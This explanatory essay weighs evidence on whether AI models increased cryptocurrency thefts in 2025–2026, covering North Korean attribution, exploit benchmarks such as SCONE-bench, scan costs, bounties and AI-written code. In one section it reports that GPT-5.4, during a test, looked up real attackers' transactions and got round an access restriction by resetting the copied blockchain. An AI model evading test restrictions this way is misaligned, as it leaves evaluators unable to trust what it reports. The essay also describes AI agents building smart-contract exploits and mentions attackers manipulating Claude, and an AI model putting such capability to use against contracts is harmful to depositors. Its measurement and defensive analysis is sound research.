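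It is also unclear how much the AI in Binance's tool mattered. The tool may have helped the attackers mainly because it could reach other employees' computers, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same permissions would have worked as well. Or the attackers may have saved time by giving it instructions in plain language. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits the first explanation slightly better. A careful database would therefore record "victim's AI system involved" for Binance and list the attackers' own use of AI as unknown.

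### North Korean groups

North Korea's share of stolen cryptocurrency was rising before capable AI models were widely available. TRM Labs puts it at less than 10% in 2020 and 2021, 22% in 2022, 37% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) gives 85% for 2026 up to 30 October, or $7.4 billion. Excluding what was stolen from Binance, the 2026 share would be about 44%.

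In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, samczsun traces the Lazarus Group, TraderTraitor and several other groups to the RGB, North Korea's military intelligence agency. The MID, a separate ministry-level body that also runs the missile program, supplies most of the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. TRM Labs attributes the KelpDAO and Binance thefts to TraderTraitor and the Drift theft to a different North Korean group. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, but North Korea denies responsibility.

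Money trails often connect a group to a theft. Part of the funding for the KelpDAO attack came from a bitcoin wallet belonging to Wu Huihui, a broker whom US prosecutors charged in 2023 with laundering Lazarus money. More came from an earlier TraderTraitor theft. Attackers have to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records where that money came from. But they can use an AI model without making a blockchain payment, so the same method can't show whether they used one.

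Even when they can trace the money, firms differ on how many thefts to attribute to North Korea. Chainalysis attributed 47 incidents to it in 2024 alone, according to Particle News, while TRM Labs counts 100 since 2017. Their estimates of the amount stolen are closer. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chainalysis puts North Korea's share of 2026 losses at 89%. Both firms presumably agree about the few largest thefts.

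North Korean hackers used fake recruiters and malicious files well before 2026. Fortune (2023) describes people slipping malicious code to employees of crypto companies, as happened at Sky Mavis, the developer behind the Ronin bridge. The Ronin theft was in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. In 2024 a TraderTraitor member posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn gave an employee of the wallet company Ginco a "job test" containing malicious code, which led to the theft of $308 million from the exchange DMM Bitcoin. The Binance interviews followed much the same plan. AI might have made them more convincing, but the plan itself isn't evidence that the attackers used AI.

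### Can key compromises serve as a comparison group?

If AI helped only with code flaws, researchers could use key compromises to control for other influences on theft. Rising token prices, for example, make both kinds of theft more attractive. If code-flaw exploits grew faster than key compromises, the difference in growth would be a rough measure of uplift.

But AI can also help attackers steal keys. Fortune reported in December 2025 that North Korean IT workers at crypto companies were using AI to pretend they were working from other countries, and that their access to privileged information led to large breaches. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs Pindrop Security, told Sabin that North Koreans submitted one in 343 job applications to the firm's customers last year and one in 47 this year. He attributes the increase to cheap AI tools for audio and video.

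Pindrop's figures imply a sevenfold rise, but the firm sells protection against this sort of impersonation, and it may have become better at spotting such applicants or gained customers that attract more of them. More applications also don't necessarily mean more thefts. Still, if even part of the rise is real and due to AI, then AI has some influence on key compromises.

Comparing growth in code-flaw exploits with growth in key compromises underestimates AI's effect on code-flaw exploits if AI also increases key compromises. To use invented figures, suppose higher prices increase every kind of theft by 20%, and AI increases code-flaw exploits by a further 60% and key compromises by a further 30%. Code-flaw exploits then grow by a factor of 1.92 (1.2 × 1.6) and key compromises by 1.56 (1.2 × 1.3). Dividing 1.92 by 1.56 gives 1.23. This removes the effect of prices, but it puts AI's effect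 on code-flaw exploits at 23% instead of 60%. If AI increased both equally, the estimate would be zero, and if it increased key compromises more, AI would appear to have reduced code-flaw exploits.

The comparison measures how much *more* AI helps with code flaws than with keys. A clearly positive result would be good evidence that AI helps attackers exploit code flaws, if nothing else affected the two types differently. We would learn very little from a result near zero.

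That proviso is hard to satisfy when so few people carry out the largest key compromises. EconoTimes cites expert estimates that TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members. If the group spends half a year on one exchange instead of several smaller targets, the number of key compromises falls and the amount stolen may rise, regardless of how much AI helps other criminals. The Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up 76% of the money stolen from January to April but only 3% of incidents. It is therefore better to compare the number of incidents than the dollars stolen, and to repeat the comparison without the thefts attributed to North Korea.

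Thefts that AI could hardly help with would be a better choice. Thefts by insiders who already controlled the keys come close, but there are probably too few of them to give a precise estimate, and databases don't reliably separate them from outside attacks.

### Evidence of AI use in single thefts

Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much a piece of evidence should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if AI was used) / P(evidence if it was not).

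Suppose we start at even odds that a group used AI in a theft, and then learn that the theft was very elaborate. If the group would carry out such a theft 30% of the time with AI and 20% of the time without it (these figures are invented), the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Records of the attackers asking a model for help with that theft would make AI use almost certain, because such records could hardly exist otherwise.

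The published evidence ranks as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. Misuse reports by AI developers. A developer can see what people ask its models to do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had manipulated its model Claude to target about 30 organizations, with success in a small number of cases, according to The Next Web. This is direct evidence that real attackers use AI, and it is the only kind on this list that does not depend on guessing from results. But it has no known connection to Drift, KelpDAO or Binance. A developer also sees only its own service, so it would miss attackers who run an open model on their own machines. Roberts mentions reports that criminal groups are collecting data on hacks to train models of their own.

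2. Inference by investigators who know the case. TRM Labs has traced the money from both April thefts and knows North Korea's earlier methods well, so its opinion deserves some weight. How confident it is depends on where one looks. Its published analysis says that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about AI in North Korean target research and deception. Nick Carlsen, a TRM investigator and former FBI analyst, went much further, calling it highly likely that the attackers used AI to choose targets and design exploits. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported the stronger version.

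3. General statements by security firms. CertiK says that AI use is difficult to prove, and Immunefi has called for more data. Neither statement is evidence about a particular theft, which is why they come below TRM Labs' inference. As descriptions of what anyone knows, though, they are probably more accurate than Carlsen's.

4. Automated incident monitors. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories and uses AI to label them as AI incidents. Its labels add no evidence to the stories, and they can remove the doubts that the original sources expressed.

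Carlsen's main reason was that "this is all stuff North Korea never used to do." But groups also change their methods because they learn from experience, recruit new people and copy other thieves. Meeting victims in person was also new, and it required no AI. An elaborate attack is somewhat more likely with AI than without it, so Carlsen's argument should raise our estimate of the chance that AI was used, but probably not as far as "highly likely". TRM Labs also sells an AI platform that it promotes as a way to disrupt AI-enabled crime, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the threat.

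More than half a dozen other researchers told Bloomberg that the sudden rise in DeFi exploits in April was itself a clear sign that attackers were using AI, according to The Next Web. This reasoning is circular if used to measure uplift. A researcher who labels thefts as AI-assisted because thefts have increased can't then use those labels to show that AI caused the increase.

The monitor's entries are even less reliable. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) states as fact that North Korean groups used AI in major breaches at KelpDAO, Drift and Zerion, a wallet provider. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* also presents AI use as fact in a $4.7 million theft. The page's stated reasoning treats a general claim, that AI has made old code easier to analyze and exploit, as a direct link to this theft.

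A third entry, the OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, treats general warnings about DeFi as a single incident with losses of $1.1 billion. That sum probably includes the April thefts, which the monitor had already listed separately. The monitor also lists the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), a story about AI preventing crime. Anyone who added up these entries would count some losses twice and include others that may not have involved AI. The monitor can still be useful for finding news stories to check, and it carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

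Even proof that attackers used AI would not establish uplift. Roberts compares North Korean hackers to the many people who use Claude to be more productive at work, and a well-funded group in 2026 has very likely asked a model to fix a script or translate a message. To estimate uplift, investigators would need to know which steps the model performed and whether the group had done them without AI before. In the Binance case, the DMM Bitcoin theft suggests that the group could already run a fake recruitment without AI.

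A theft database could handle all this with one column for the attackers' use of AI. The entry would be "documented" if logs or recovered tools show it, "inferred" if an investigator on the case argues for it, "alleged" if the only source is a headline or monitor, and "unknown" otherwise. "Unknown" must not count as "no", because most thefts get no investigation that could reveal AI use. Drift and KelpDAO would be "inferred". Binance would barely qualify as "inferred", because Carlsen's comments after that theft concerned TraderTraitor's recent methods in general.

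## Testing what AI models could have stolen

Researchers usually can't tell whether a thief used AI, but they can test whether an AI model could have carried out the same theft. They copy the blockchain as it stood just before the attack and let the model try to steal from the copy. In one such test, the amount models stole in simulation grew at a rate of about 600-fold a year, while recorded thefts less than tripled.

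### How a past theft becomes a test

A blockchain's history is public, so anyone can rebuild the exact balances and programs that existed at a given block. Xiao and colleagues used this to build SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, the community collection of re-enacted attacks. The researchers used three language models to screen out thefts by deception or stolen keys, and people settled disagreements between the models.

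For each case, an isolated computer runs a copy of the blockchain from before the theft. The model gets the contract's source code, its balances, ordinary programming tools and a million units of the blockchain's own currency, such as ether. It has an hour to write a program that earns a profit of at least 0.1 units. Xiao and colleagues convert the profit to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Each model gets eight attempts at each case, and only the best one counts.

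This is easier than real theft in one important way, because the researchers have already picked a contract that has a flaw and a moment when it holds money. A real attacker has to find both. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the simulated takings are revenue, not profit, because they leave out the cost of searching the contracts that turn out to be sound.

### Why only recent thefts are a fair test

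Within days of a theft, security firms often publish an explanation of how it worked, and DeFiHackLabs may add working code that reproduces it. A model trained on this material may copy the published attack instead of working it out. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by using thefts that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested directly for memorized answers. Their system, A1, lets a language model read contracts and try out attacks on a copied blockchain. It reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts for a simulated $9.33 million, $8.59 million of it from the 2021 theft from a project called Uranium. Gervais and Zhou then deleted all the functions, the working parts of the code, from eight of the contracts and asked the models to find the flaws again. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, the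 only two models that had reproduced the Uranium theft, still confidently named the flaw in the deleted code. Memorization may have been limited to a few cases, as Gervais and Zhou conclude, but one of them was Uranium, which supplied 92% of the money.

A model can also find the answer during the test. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of the investment firm a16z tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on twenty thefts that involved price manipulation. The model made a profit in ten of them, but they found that it had been looking up the real attackers' transactions. Once they cut off access to later data, it succeeded in only two. During testing, it also got around the restriction by resetting the copied blockchain to a later date.

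Even a model's training cutoff can be uncertain. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats every theft since the start of 2025 as new to the models. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest cutoff in a group of models that includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at January 2026, so Opus 4.7's training data may include accounts of some of those thefts. In *CyberChainBench*, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the flaw in 36% of thefts from before 2025 but only 21% of later ones. Its score for writing working exploits fell less, from 45% to 39%. Both gaps might be larger if all the later thefts were new to the model.

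### What SCONE-bench found

Ten models together reproduced 207 of the 405 thefts, for a simulated $550.1 million. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of the 34 thefts that happened after their knowledge cutoffs, for up to $4.6 million. The success rates were similar, at 51% and 56%, so remembering past thefts probably didn't raise the overall rate much, unless the newer thefts were easier.

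The dollar total depends on very few cases. Thefts from two projects, FPC and WebKeyDAO, made up 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million across the 13 recent thefts it reproduced, and $3.5 million of that came from FPC. GPT-5 also succeeded with FPC but took only $1.12 million, because it was less thorough in attacking everything with the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure dollars because a count of successes would treat these two results as equal. That is a fair argument, but when results are measured in dollars, one case can determine which model looks best.

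In about a year, the best result on recent thefts rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues estimate that revenue doubled roughly every 1.3 months.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts reported since 1 January. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general release, reproduced all 12 and took about $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Among models since Opus 4.5, revenue had doubled every 0.7 months.

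One case probably accounts for most of this total too. The real thief took about $26 million from Truebit, and if Mythos Preview took as much, that contract supplied three-quarters of its revenue. Mythos Preview solved all 12 cases, so a better model could score higher only by taking more money from the same contracts.

### Why other tests give lower scores

*Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study by a different team from the one behind SCONE-bench, tested five models on 38 real incidents. The best model produced four working exploits, and two others produced one each.

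OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark the company built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 flaws found in 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting such flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Most of the flaws come from public contests to find errors in code. The models attack them on a clean local blockchain, without the many other contracts that surround a real project. OpenAI acknowledges that widely used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

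*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 22 real thefts instead. All 22 happened after the release of every model tested, which is a stricter rule than using the models' stated training cutoffs. The best model identified the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. But when five models each tried to exploit all 22 flaws, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 reproduced 13 of 20 thefts despite being older than all five of those models. The eight attempts SCONE-bench allows per case can't explain the difference. To solve 65% of cases within eight attempts, a model must succeed in at least 12% of single attempts on average (1 − 0.35^(1/8) ≈ 0.12). At that rate, we would expect the five newer models to succeed about 13 times in 110 attempts. The time limits can't explain the difference either, because Peng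 and colleagues allowed six hours and SCONE-bench allows one.

The amount of help probably matters more. SCONE-bench gives the model the code, the balances and a large sum to trade with, while the models in the other test had to gather information from the copied blockchain and obtain the money for the attack themselves. The thefts also differ, and some may be harder. Memory could also have helped Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025, after most or all of its 20 cases, and may have learned about some of them if its stated training cutoff is not exact.

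Other results confirm that giving a model help can greatly change its score. When Park and Gleason gave GPT-5.4 guidance drawn from the 20 thefts themselves, its successes rose from two to 14. Even in the cases where it failed, the model had identified the weakness, but it then missed a step or wrongly concluded that the attack would be unprofitable. Lowering the required profit from $10,000 to $100 made it give up less often. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connected a model to an organized store of knowledge about past attacks and reproduced 85 of 88 thefts, about twice A1's success rate. The store excluded the test cases, but the underlying model's training data may still have included descriptions of them.

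A low score is weak evidence that a model could not have carried out a theft, because the score reflects what the model achieved with one set of tools. An attacker with months to work could build better tools.

Cheap models are not far behind the best. Huang and colleagues told each model which function was flawed and what kind of flaw it had, then measured how much of the real thief's profit it could capture. Across 200 cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7% at $2.39 per case, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 36.6% at $0.37.

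Nobody appears to have published SCONE-bench scores for the models of autumn 2026, though those models did well in other hacking tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the earlier Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Outsiders can't always check such results, because the public model refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The newer models can very probably do at least as well on smart contracts as Mythos Preview did, but measuring how much better they are would take a harder test than the 12 thefts Mythos Preview solved.

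### The cost of searching for new flaws

The October 2025 scan of 2,849 recent contracts comes closer to what a real attacker faces, because the contracts had no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two flaws, worth a combined $3,694. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. On average, each flaw therefore cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847, for a net gain of $109 per flaw.

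The expected profit per contract is

profit = p × V − c,

where p is the chance that the scan finds an exploitable flaw, V is the average value of a flaw and c is the cost of scanning one contract. Here p is 2/2,849, or about 0.07%, so the expected revenue is $1.30 per contract and the profit is 8 cents. The scan breaks even when V = c/p, which is $1,738.

Small changes can turn this profit into a loss or multiply it many times.

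| Change to the scan | Revenue | Model costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,694 | $3,476 | $218 |
| First flaw exploited in June, when it was worth most | $20,200 | $3,476 | $16,700 |
| White hat secures the first contract in time | $1,200 | $3,476 | −$2,300 |
| Equally fast rival wins half the races | $1,847 | $3,476 | −$1,629 |
| Better filter removes half the sound contracts | $3,694 | $1,738 | $1,956 |
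| Scanning costs $0.37 per contract | $3,694 | $1,054 | $2,640 |

The last row uses DeepSeek's cost from the test by Huang and colleagues. This optimistically assumes that a cheaper model would find the same two flaws without being told where to look.

Two flaws are also too few to estimate p well. If the number of flaws found follows a Poisson distribution, a count of two is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the break-even value could be anywhere from $480 to $14,000.

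Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed to produce a successful exploit fell by 70%. But that figure covers only successful exploits, and 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, so the cost of a scan depends mainly on how much a model costs to run on a sound contract before it stops looking.

The sum also leaves out the attacker's labor, and $218 would pay a programmer for perhaps two hours. Rivals found both flaws too, one of them within four days, so a thief who ran the same scan but waited to act might have earned nothing. Scanning small new contracts was therefore barely profitable in October 2025. Scanning would have earned much more for anyone who could find richer targets, such as old contracts that still held large deposits.

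### Do attackers profit more than defenders?

Gervais and Zhou extend the break-even sum to a race between an attacker and a defender who scan the same contracts with the same tool. Each wins half the time. The attacker's prize is the full value V, while the defender's is a bug bounty, a reward for reporting the flaw, which they set at 10% of V. With a scanning cost of $3 and one exploitable contract in 1,000, they get

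attacker's break-even value = 2c/p = 2 × $3 / 0.001 = $6,000

defender's break-even value = 2c/(0.1 × p) = $60,000.

An attacker can therefore afford to search for flaws in contracts that hold too little money to interest a bounty hunter. The advantage also compounds, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty pays for only about 3,300.

Putting the costs from the October 2025 scan into the same formula gives $3,476 for the attacker and about $35,000 for the defender. The attacker's figure is almost twice what the average flaw was worth, so neither would have made money.

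Bounties can be far below 10% of the money at risk. Liang and colleagues earned $2,900 for reporting flaws that put $70.6 million at risk, or about 0.004%. That reward is tiny even if a thief could not have taken the full amount.

The conclusion changes when developers scan their own contracts before deploying them. They protect the full value and have no rival to beat, so a scan breaks even at c/p, or $3,000, half the attacker's figure. The tenfold disadvantage applies to outsiders who work for bounties. It matters most for abandoned contracts, which no developer has a reason to scan. It also matters when the finders of a flaw can't reach the developers, as happened with both flaws in the October scan.

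Gervais and Zhou also studied how quickly a defender has to act. o3-pro's chance of finding a working exploit before the real attack falls from 46.5% with immediate detection to 21.0% after a week, a drop of a little over half. That is serious, but much less dramatic than their summary suggests. The summary compares 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week, but the first range is the chance that a run finishes before the real attack, while the second also requires the run to find a working exploit.

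### Why thefts didn't grow 600-fold

Doubling every 1.3 months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/1.3), or about 600, in a year. At the faster rate Cheng and colleagues found, the factor would be more than 140,000.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue from recent thefts, over about a year to late 2025 | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 920-fold |
| Share of those thefts reproduced | 2% | 56% | 28-fold |
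| Recorded incidents, January to November 2025 and 2026 | 134 | 377 | 2.8-fold |
| Recorded losses without the largest theft, same months | $1.19 billion | $2.48 billion | 2.1-fold |

The 920-fold growth in the first row is measured from one model's result to the combined best of three models, so it is a little higher than the fitted trend.

Much of the gap comes from measuring money instead of successes. The share of thefts that models could reproduce grew 28-fold and can't double again without passing 100%. Scores on EVMbench, which are also percentages, roughly doubled in the six months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Revenue that doubles every 1.3 months would have grown about 25-fold in that time. A few high-value cases also make revenue grow faster. Without FPC and WebKeyDAO, the $4.6 million falls to about $370,000, and the growth falls to roughly 74-fold if none of the original $5,000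 came from those two.

The simulated sums also started out very small compared with real theft. The $4.6 million is less than 0.2% of the $2.69 billion that thieves took from January to November 2025. The $35 million from the 2026 test is only about 8% of the roughly $440 million that thieves took by exploiting code flaws in the first eleven months of that year. Fast growth from a small base would hardly show in the totals, even if every simulated dollar had been stolen in addition to the real thefts.

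Every case in SCONE-bench is a theft that somebody carried out, so very few of these thefts would have been extra if attackers had used AI models. If they had used models for all of them, the models would have replaced human work and the number of thefts would have stayed the same. AI adds to the count only when it leads to thefts from contracts that people would have left alone.

The October scan gives a rough idea of how many such thefts were available. It covered contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months and found two flaws, or about four a year. A real attacker also found one of them. Recorded incidents rose by 243 between the two eleven-month periods. At that rate, scanning new tokens on one blockchain with the models of 2025 could explain almost none of the increase. Later models may find far more flaws, and attackers can also search other blockchains and older contracts,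 but no published scan shows how many flaws that would uncover.

The amount of money available to steal is also limited. In July 2026 DeFi held about $74 billion, roughly 2,100 times what Mythos Preview took in the test. Revenue that doubled every 0.7 months would exceed that amount in less than eight months. Long before then, attackers would run short of contracts that are both flawed and well funded.

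Attackers also need time to adopt new tools, and the strongest models are not always on general release.

Defenders have the same models. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reports, citing Immunefi, that AI helped researchers find 37 critical flaws in November. That is about twice the average of 17 code-flaw exploits a month from January to November. Some of those flaws might never have led to a theft, but each one that developers fix removes a target. Better models can therefore raise simulated revenue on old thefts while preventing some new ones.

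The choice of past thefts as test cases seems the most important of these explanations, because it would leave a gap even if attackers had adopted every new model immediately. Adoption and defense probably matter too, but there are no good figures for either.

### Dating when a theft came within AI's reach

Reproducing past thefts is most useful for working out when AI became able to carry out a particular kind of attack. The Truebit theft of 8 January 2026 is a good example because Gabi Urrutia of Halborn considered it a likely case of AI help. In the May test, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 reproduced it. Opus 4.7's predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not come out until 5 February, so none of the tested models that were publicly available on the day of the theft reproduced it alone in eight attempts.

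This makes it less likely that the thief had a model attack Truebit without guidance, but it doesn't rule out AI help. Cheng and colleagues report results only for Anthropic's models, and a model can do better with help from a person who already suspects a flaw. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints from people raised a model's exploit score from 65% to 96%.

Xiao and colleagues write that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 without human help. That estimate comes from 34 cases in a collection that leaves out thefts involving stolen keys or deception, so it doesn't apply to all the thefts of that year. Some of the models were also released after the thefts they could reproduce. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could reproduce the WebKeyDAO theft of March 2025, but Anthropic didn't release the model until September. To find out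 which thefts needed no human expert at the time, researchers would have to test each one using only models that were already available.

A successful test wouldn't show that the original thief used AI. A1 reproduced the Uranium theft using o3-pro, but the thief had carried it out without an AI model four years before o3-pro was released.

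## Accounting for explanations other than attacker AI

Recorded thefts rose 2.8-fold between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. To estimate how much of that increase came from attackers' use of AI, a researcher has to estimate the effect of everything else that changed. These effects multiply, so five separate changes that each raised thefts by 23% would together account for the whole increase (1.23⁵ ≈ 2.8). Even a modest effect can therefore matter. Some changes reduce thefts. If better defense cut them by 30%, everything else must have raised them fourfold (2.8 / 0.7 = 4).

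### Defenders' use of AI

When defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, attackers have fewer targets, so theft records understate how much AI helps attackers. Immunefi confirmed 37 critical flaws in November 2026, up from six in November 2025. From January to November 2026, 207 researchers found at least one critical flaw, up from 107 in the same months of 2025.

Thefts could fall even while AI helps attackers, if AI also helps defenders. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 flawed contracts hold money, and each month attackers find 1% of the remaining flaws while defenders find 3%. Thieves rob ten contracts in the first month. If AI doubles the attackers' rate and triples the defenders', there are 20 thefts in the first month, but the flaws run out faster. After about nine months, monthly thefts fall below what they would have been if neither side had AI, and after a year there are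 about five a month instead of six. Attackers without AI would have managed fewer than three a month against the same AI-assisted defenders, so uplift is still positive. New contracts would slow this decline by adding flaws.

White-hat rescues also lower recorded losses. White's *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* describes thefts through an old payment system that the marketplace Magic Eden had stopped using. Thieves took many NFTs (unique digital collectibles) and about $1.78 million in ether tokens. White hats took control of another 23,155 NFTs to return them, and their organizer valued these at more than $5.7 million.

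zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* gives an even closer comparison, between two systems that verify zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Both systems had the same kind of setup mistake, which zkSecurity says a very simple AI prompt can detect. White hats rescued about $1.5 million from one, and an attacker took 5 ether from the other. In a list of thefts, only the 5 ether would appear.

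The number of thefts that defenders prevented is hard to estimate. Beyer cites a 2021 study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that six analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. At that rate, fixing November's 37 flaws would have prevented less than one theft. If thieves would have exploited all 37, the fixes prevented slightly more thefts than the 2026 monthly average of 34. Flaws that Immunefi has confirmed as critical are probably much more exploitable than those a tool flags, but the range of plausible estimates is still wide.

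### Bug bounties as a second measure of discovery

Finding a flaw for a reward takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit, so bounty reports are also a measure of AI-aided discovery. They are better than theft records in some ways, because the platform can ask researchers which tools they used, someone has verified each confirmed flaw, and rejected reports record failed attempts. If AI has made flaws easier to find, bounty findings and code-flaw exploits should both rise. If only thefts had risen, the cause would more likely be something that affects only thieves or the theft databases.

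Both did rise, but the sixfold increase from one November to the next exaggerates the change. If each of the 107 successful researchers in 2025 found a different flaw, there were at least ten or so a month, so the six in November 2025 was low even for that year. Immunefi has 7,695 confirmed bounty reports and rates roughly one in five as critical. Over five years, that is about 25 critical flaws a month. Unless the monthly counts use a narrower definition, November 2026 was about 50% above that average, and November 2025 was far below it.

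The near-doubling of successful researchers is better evidence, although more people were also looking for flaws. Immunefi has put its registered researchers at roughly 60,000, and The Block reported more than 92,000 in mid-2026. If the lower figure is right for 2025, the share who found a critical flaw rose only from 0.18% to 0.23%. But this calculation may remove part of AI's effect, since some people probably signed up because AI had made the work feasible for them. A better method would be to follow a fixed group of researchers already active before 2025.

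Old flaws turn up in bounty programs even without AI. Of the programs that had run on Immunefi for at least five years, 93.9% had paid for at least one critical flaw. A steady rate of 0.56 critical flaws per program per year would produce about that share (1 − e^(−0.56 × 5) ≈ 0.94). A first critical report in a five-year-old program is therefore weak evidence that AI has had an effect.

Low-quality reports make bounty data harder to use. zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditing tool, says programs are filling with duplicates and "AI slop" alongside valuable findings. Suppose reports to one platform triple from 1,000 to 3,000 a month, while the real flaws among them rise from 100 to 150 (again, invented figures). Discovery has risen by half, but the report count suggests it has tripled, and the share of valid reports has fallen from 10% to 5%. If the platform's staff can check only 2,000 reports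 a month, in order of arrival, they will confirm about 100 flaws and discovery will appear flat.

To avoid these errors, researchers should count distinct confirmed flaws by submission date, after allowing time for checking. They should also compare only programs that stayed open throughout, because zkSecurity says it is becoming normal to close programs that attract too much AI noise. Duplicate reports of real flaws are worth recording separately, because if several people report the same flaw within days, it has become easy to find and a thief may soon find it too.

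### Faulty code written with AI

Developers who use AI to write contracts may deploy more flaws, which would raise thefts and inflate the apparent uplift even if attackers were no more capable than before. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) found that contracts written by language models frequently had serious vulnerabilities and were unfit for deployment without extensive auditing and repair. Because people write flawed contracts too, AI-written code increases thefts only if it is worse than the code it replaces or if AI helps people deploy more contracts than they otherwise would.

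The best-known case is a loss at the lending service Moonwell on 15 February 2026. Moonwell's users borrow against collateral, and if the collateral becomes worth too little, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. An update that evening caused Moonwell's contracts to price cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether (about $2,200), at about $1.12. Bots that watch for undercollateralized loans repaid very little and took 1,096 cbETH. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt.

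AI's role is less clear than the headlines suggested. Protos says the error came from a Moonwell contributor's code change, which named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. But Rekt's *Moonwell* lists Claude's contributions as small improvements, such as a check for negative prices, and the faulty price setting isn't among them. Rekt then says the AI made the error, but its own list doesn't support that. The confirmed facts are that Claude worked on a change containing the error and that neither Claude nor the AI reviewer Copilot caught it. The human reviewers missed it too, and 99.1% of the votes cast approved the change.

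This kind of mistake can happen without AI. Moonwell had already lost $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November through other pricing failures, which neither Rekt nor Protos connects to AI-written code. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy argued that automated tests normally catch such errors whether a person or an AI writes the code, but Moonwell had no test for whether a price was sensible.

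Whether the February loss belongs in a theft count is also debatable. White calls it an attack in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*, while Rekt says there was no hacker and the bots followed Moonwell's rules. Including it adds one to the count, even though no attacker found a flaw in advance.

One loss of $1.78 million is about 0.4% of what thieves took through code flaws from January to November 2026. Many more thefts may have involved AI-written code, since developers don't always say when they use AI. To find out, researchers could check who or what wrote the flawed lines in each robbed contract, then do the same for similar contracts that nobody has robbed. If AI had written 40% of the code in both groups, there would be no sign that AI-written code was more dangerous.

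Faulty AI-written code can't explain thefts that exploited flaws older than capable AI models, such as the thefts at Truebit and Balancer. It is also less likely to explain the many other exploits of contracts at least a year old, because developers probably used AI much less when they wrote those contracts.

### Copied attacks

DeFi developers copy each other's code, so discovering one vulnerability can lead to many thefts. A researcher who counts every theft as a separate discovery will overestimate AI uplift.

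The thefts from Utopia and FFIST, seven hours apart in July 2023, are a good example from before AI agents could build exploits by themselves. *DeFiScreener* explains that both projects used nearly the same function for giving away tokens, which could overwrite a trading pool's token balance and make the pool badly misprice the token.

Copying was common even earlier. The 2022 survey of DeFi attacks, *SoK*, compared the compiled code of attackers' contracts and sorted similar ones into 23 clusters, using an 80% similarity threshold. In one case, two attackers exploited the same function in two bridges derived from the same contract.

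*GenDetect* (2026) found more than 750 attacks over three years that repeated published exploits and caused $2 billion in total losses. More than 37% of the original attacks led to between two and ten copies. These copies can't simply be subtracted from the usual theft counts, because *GenDetect* must be counting many attacks that Immunefi merges or leaves out. It found about 250 copies a year, while Immunefi counted fewer than 100 incidents of all kinds in each year from 2023 to 2025.

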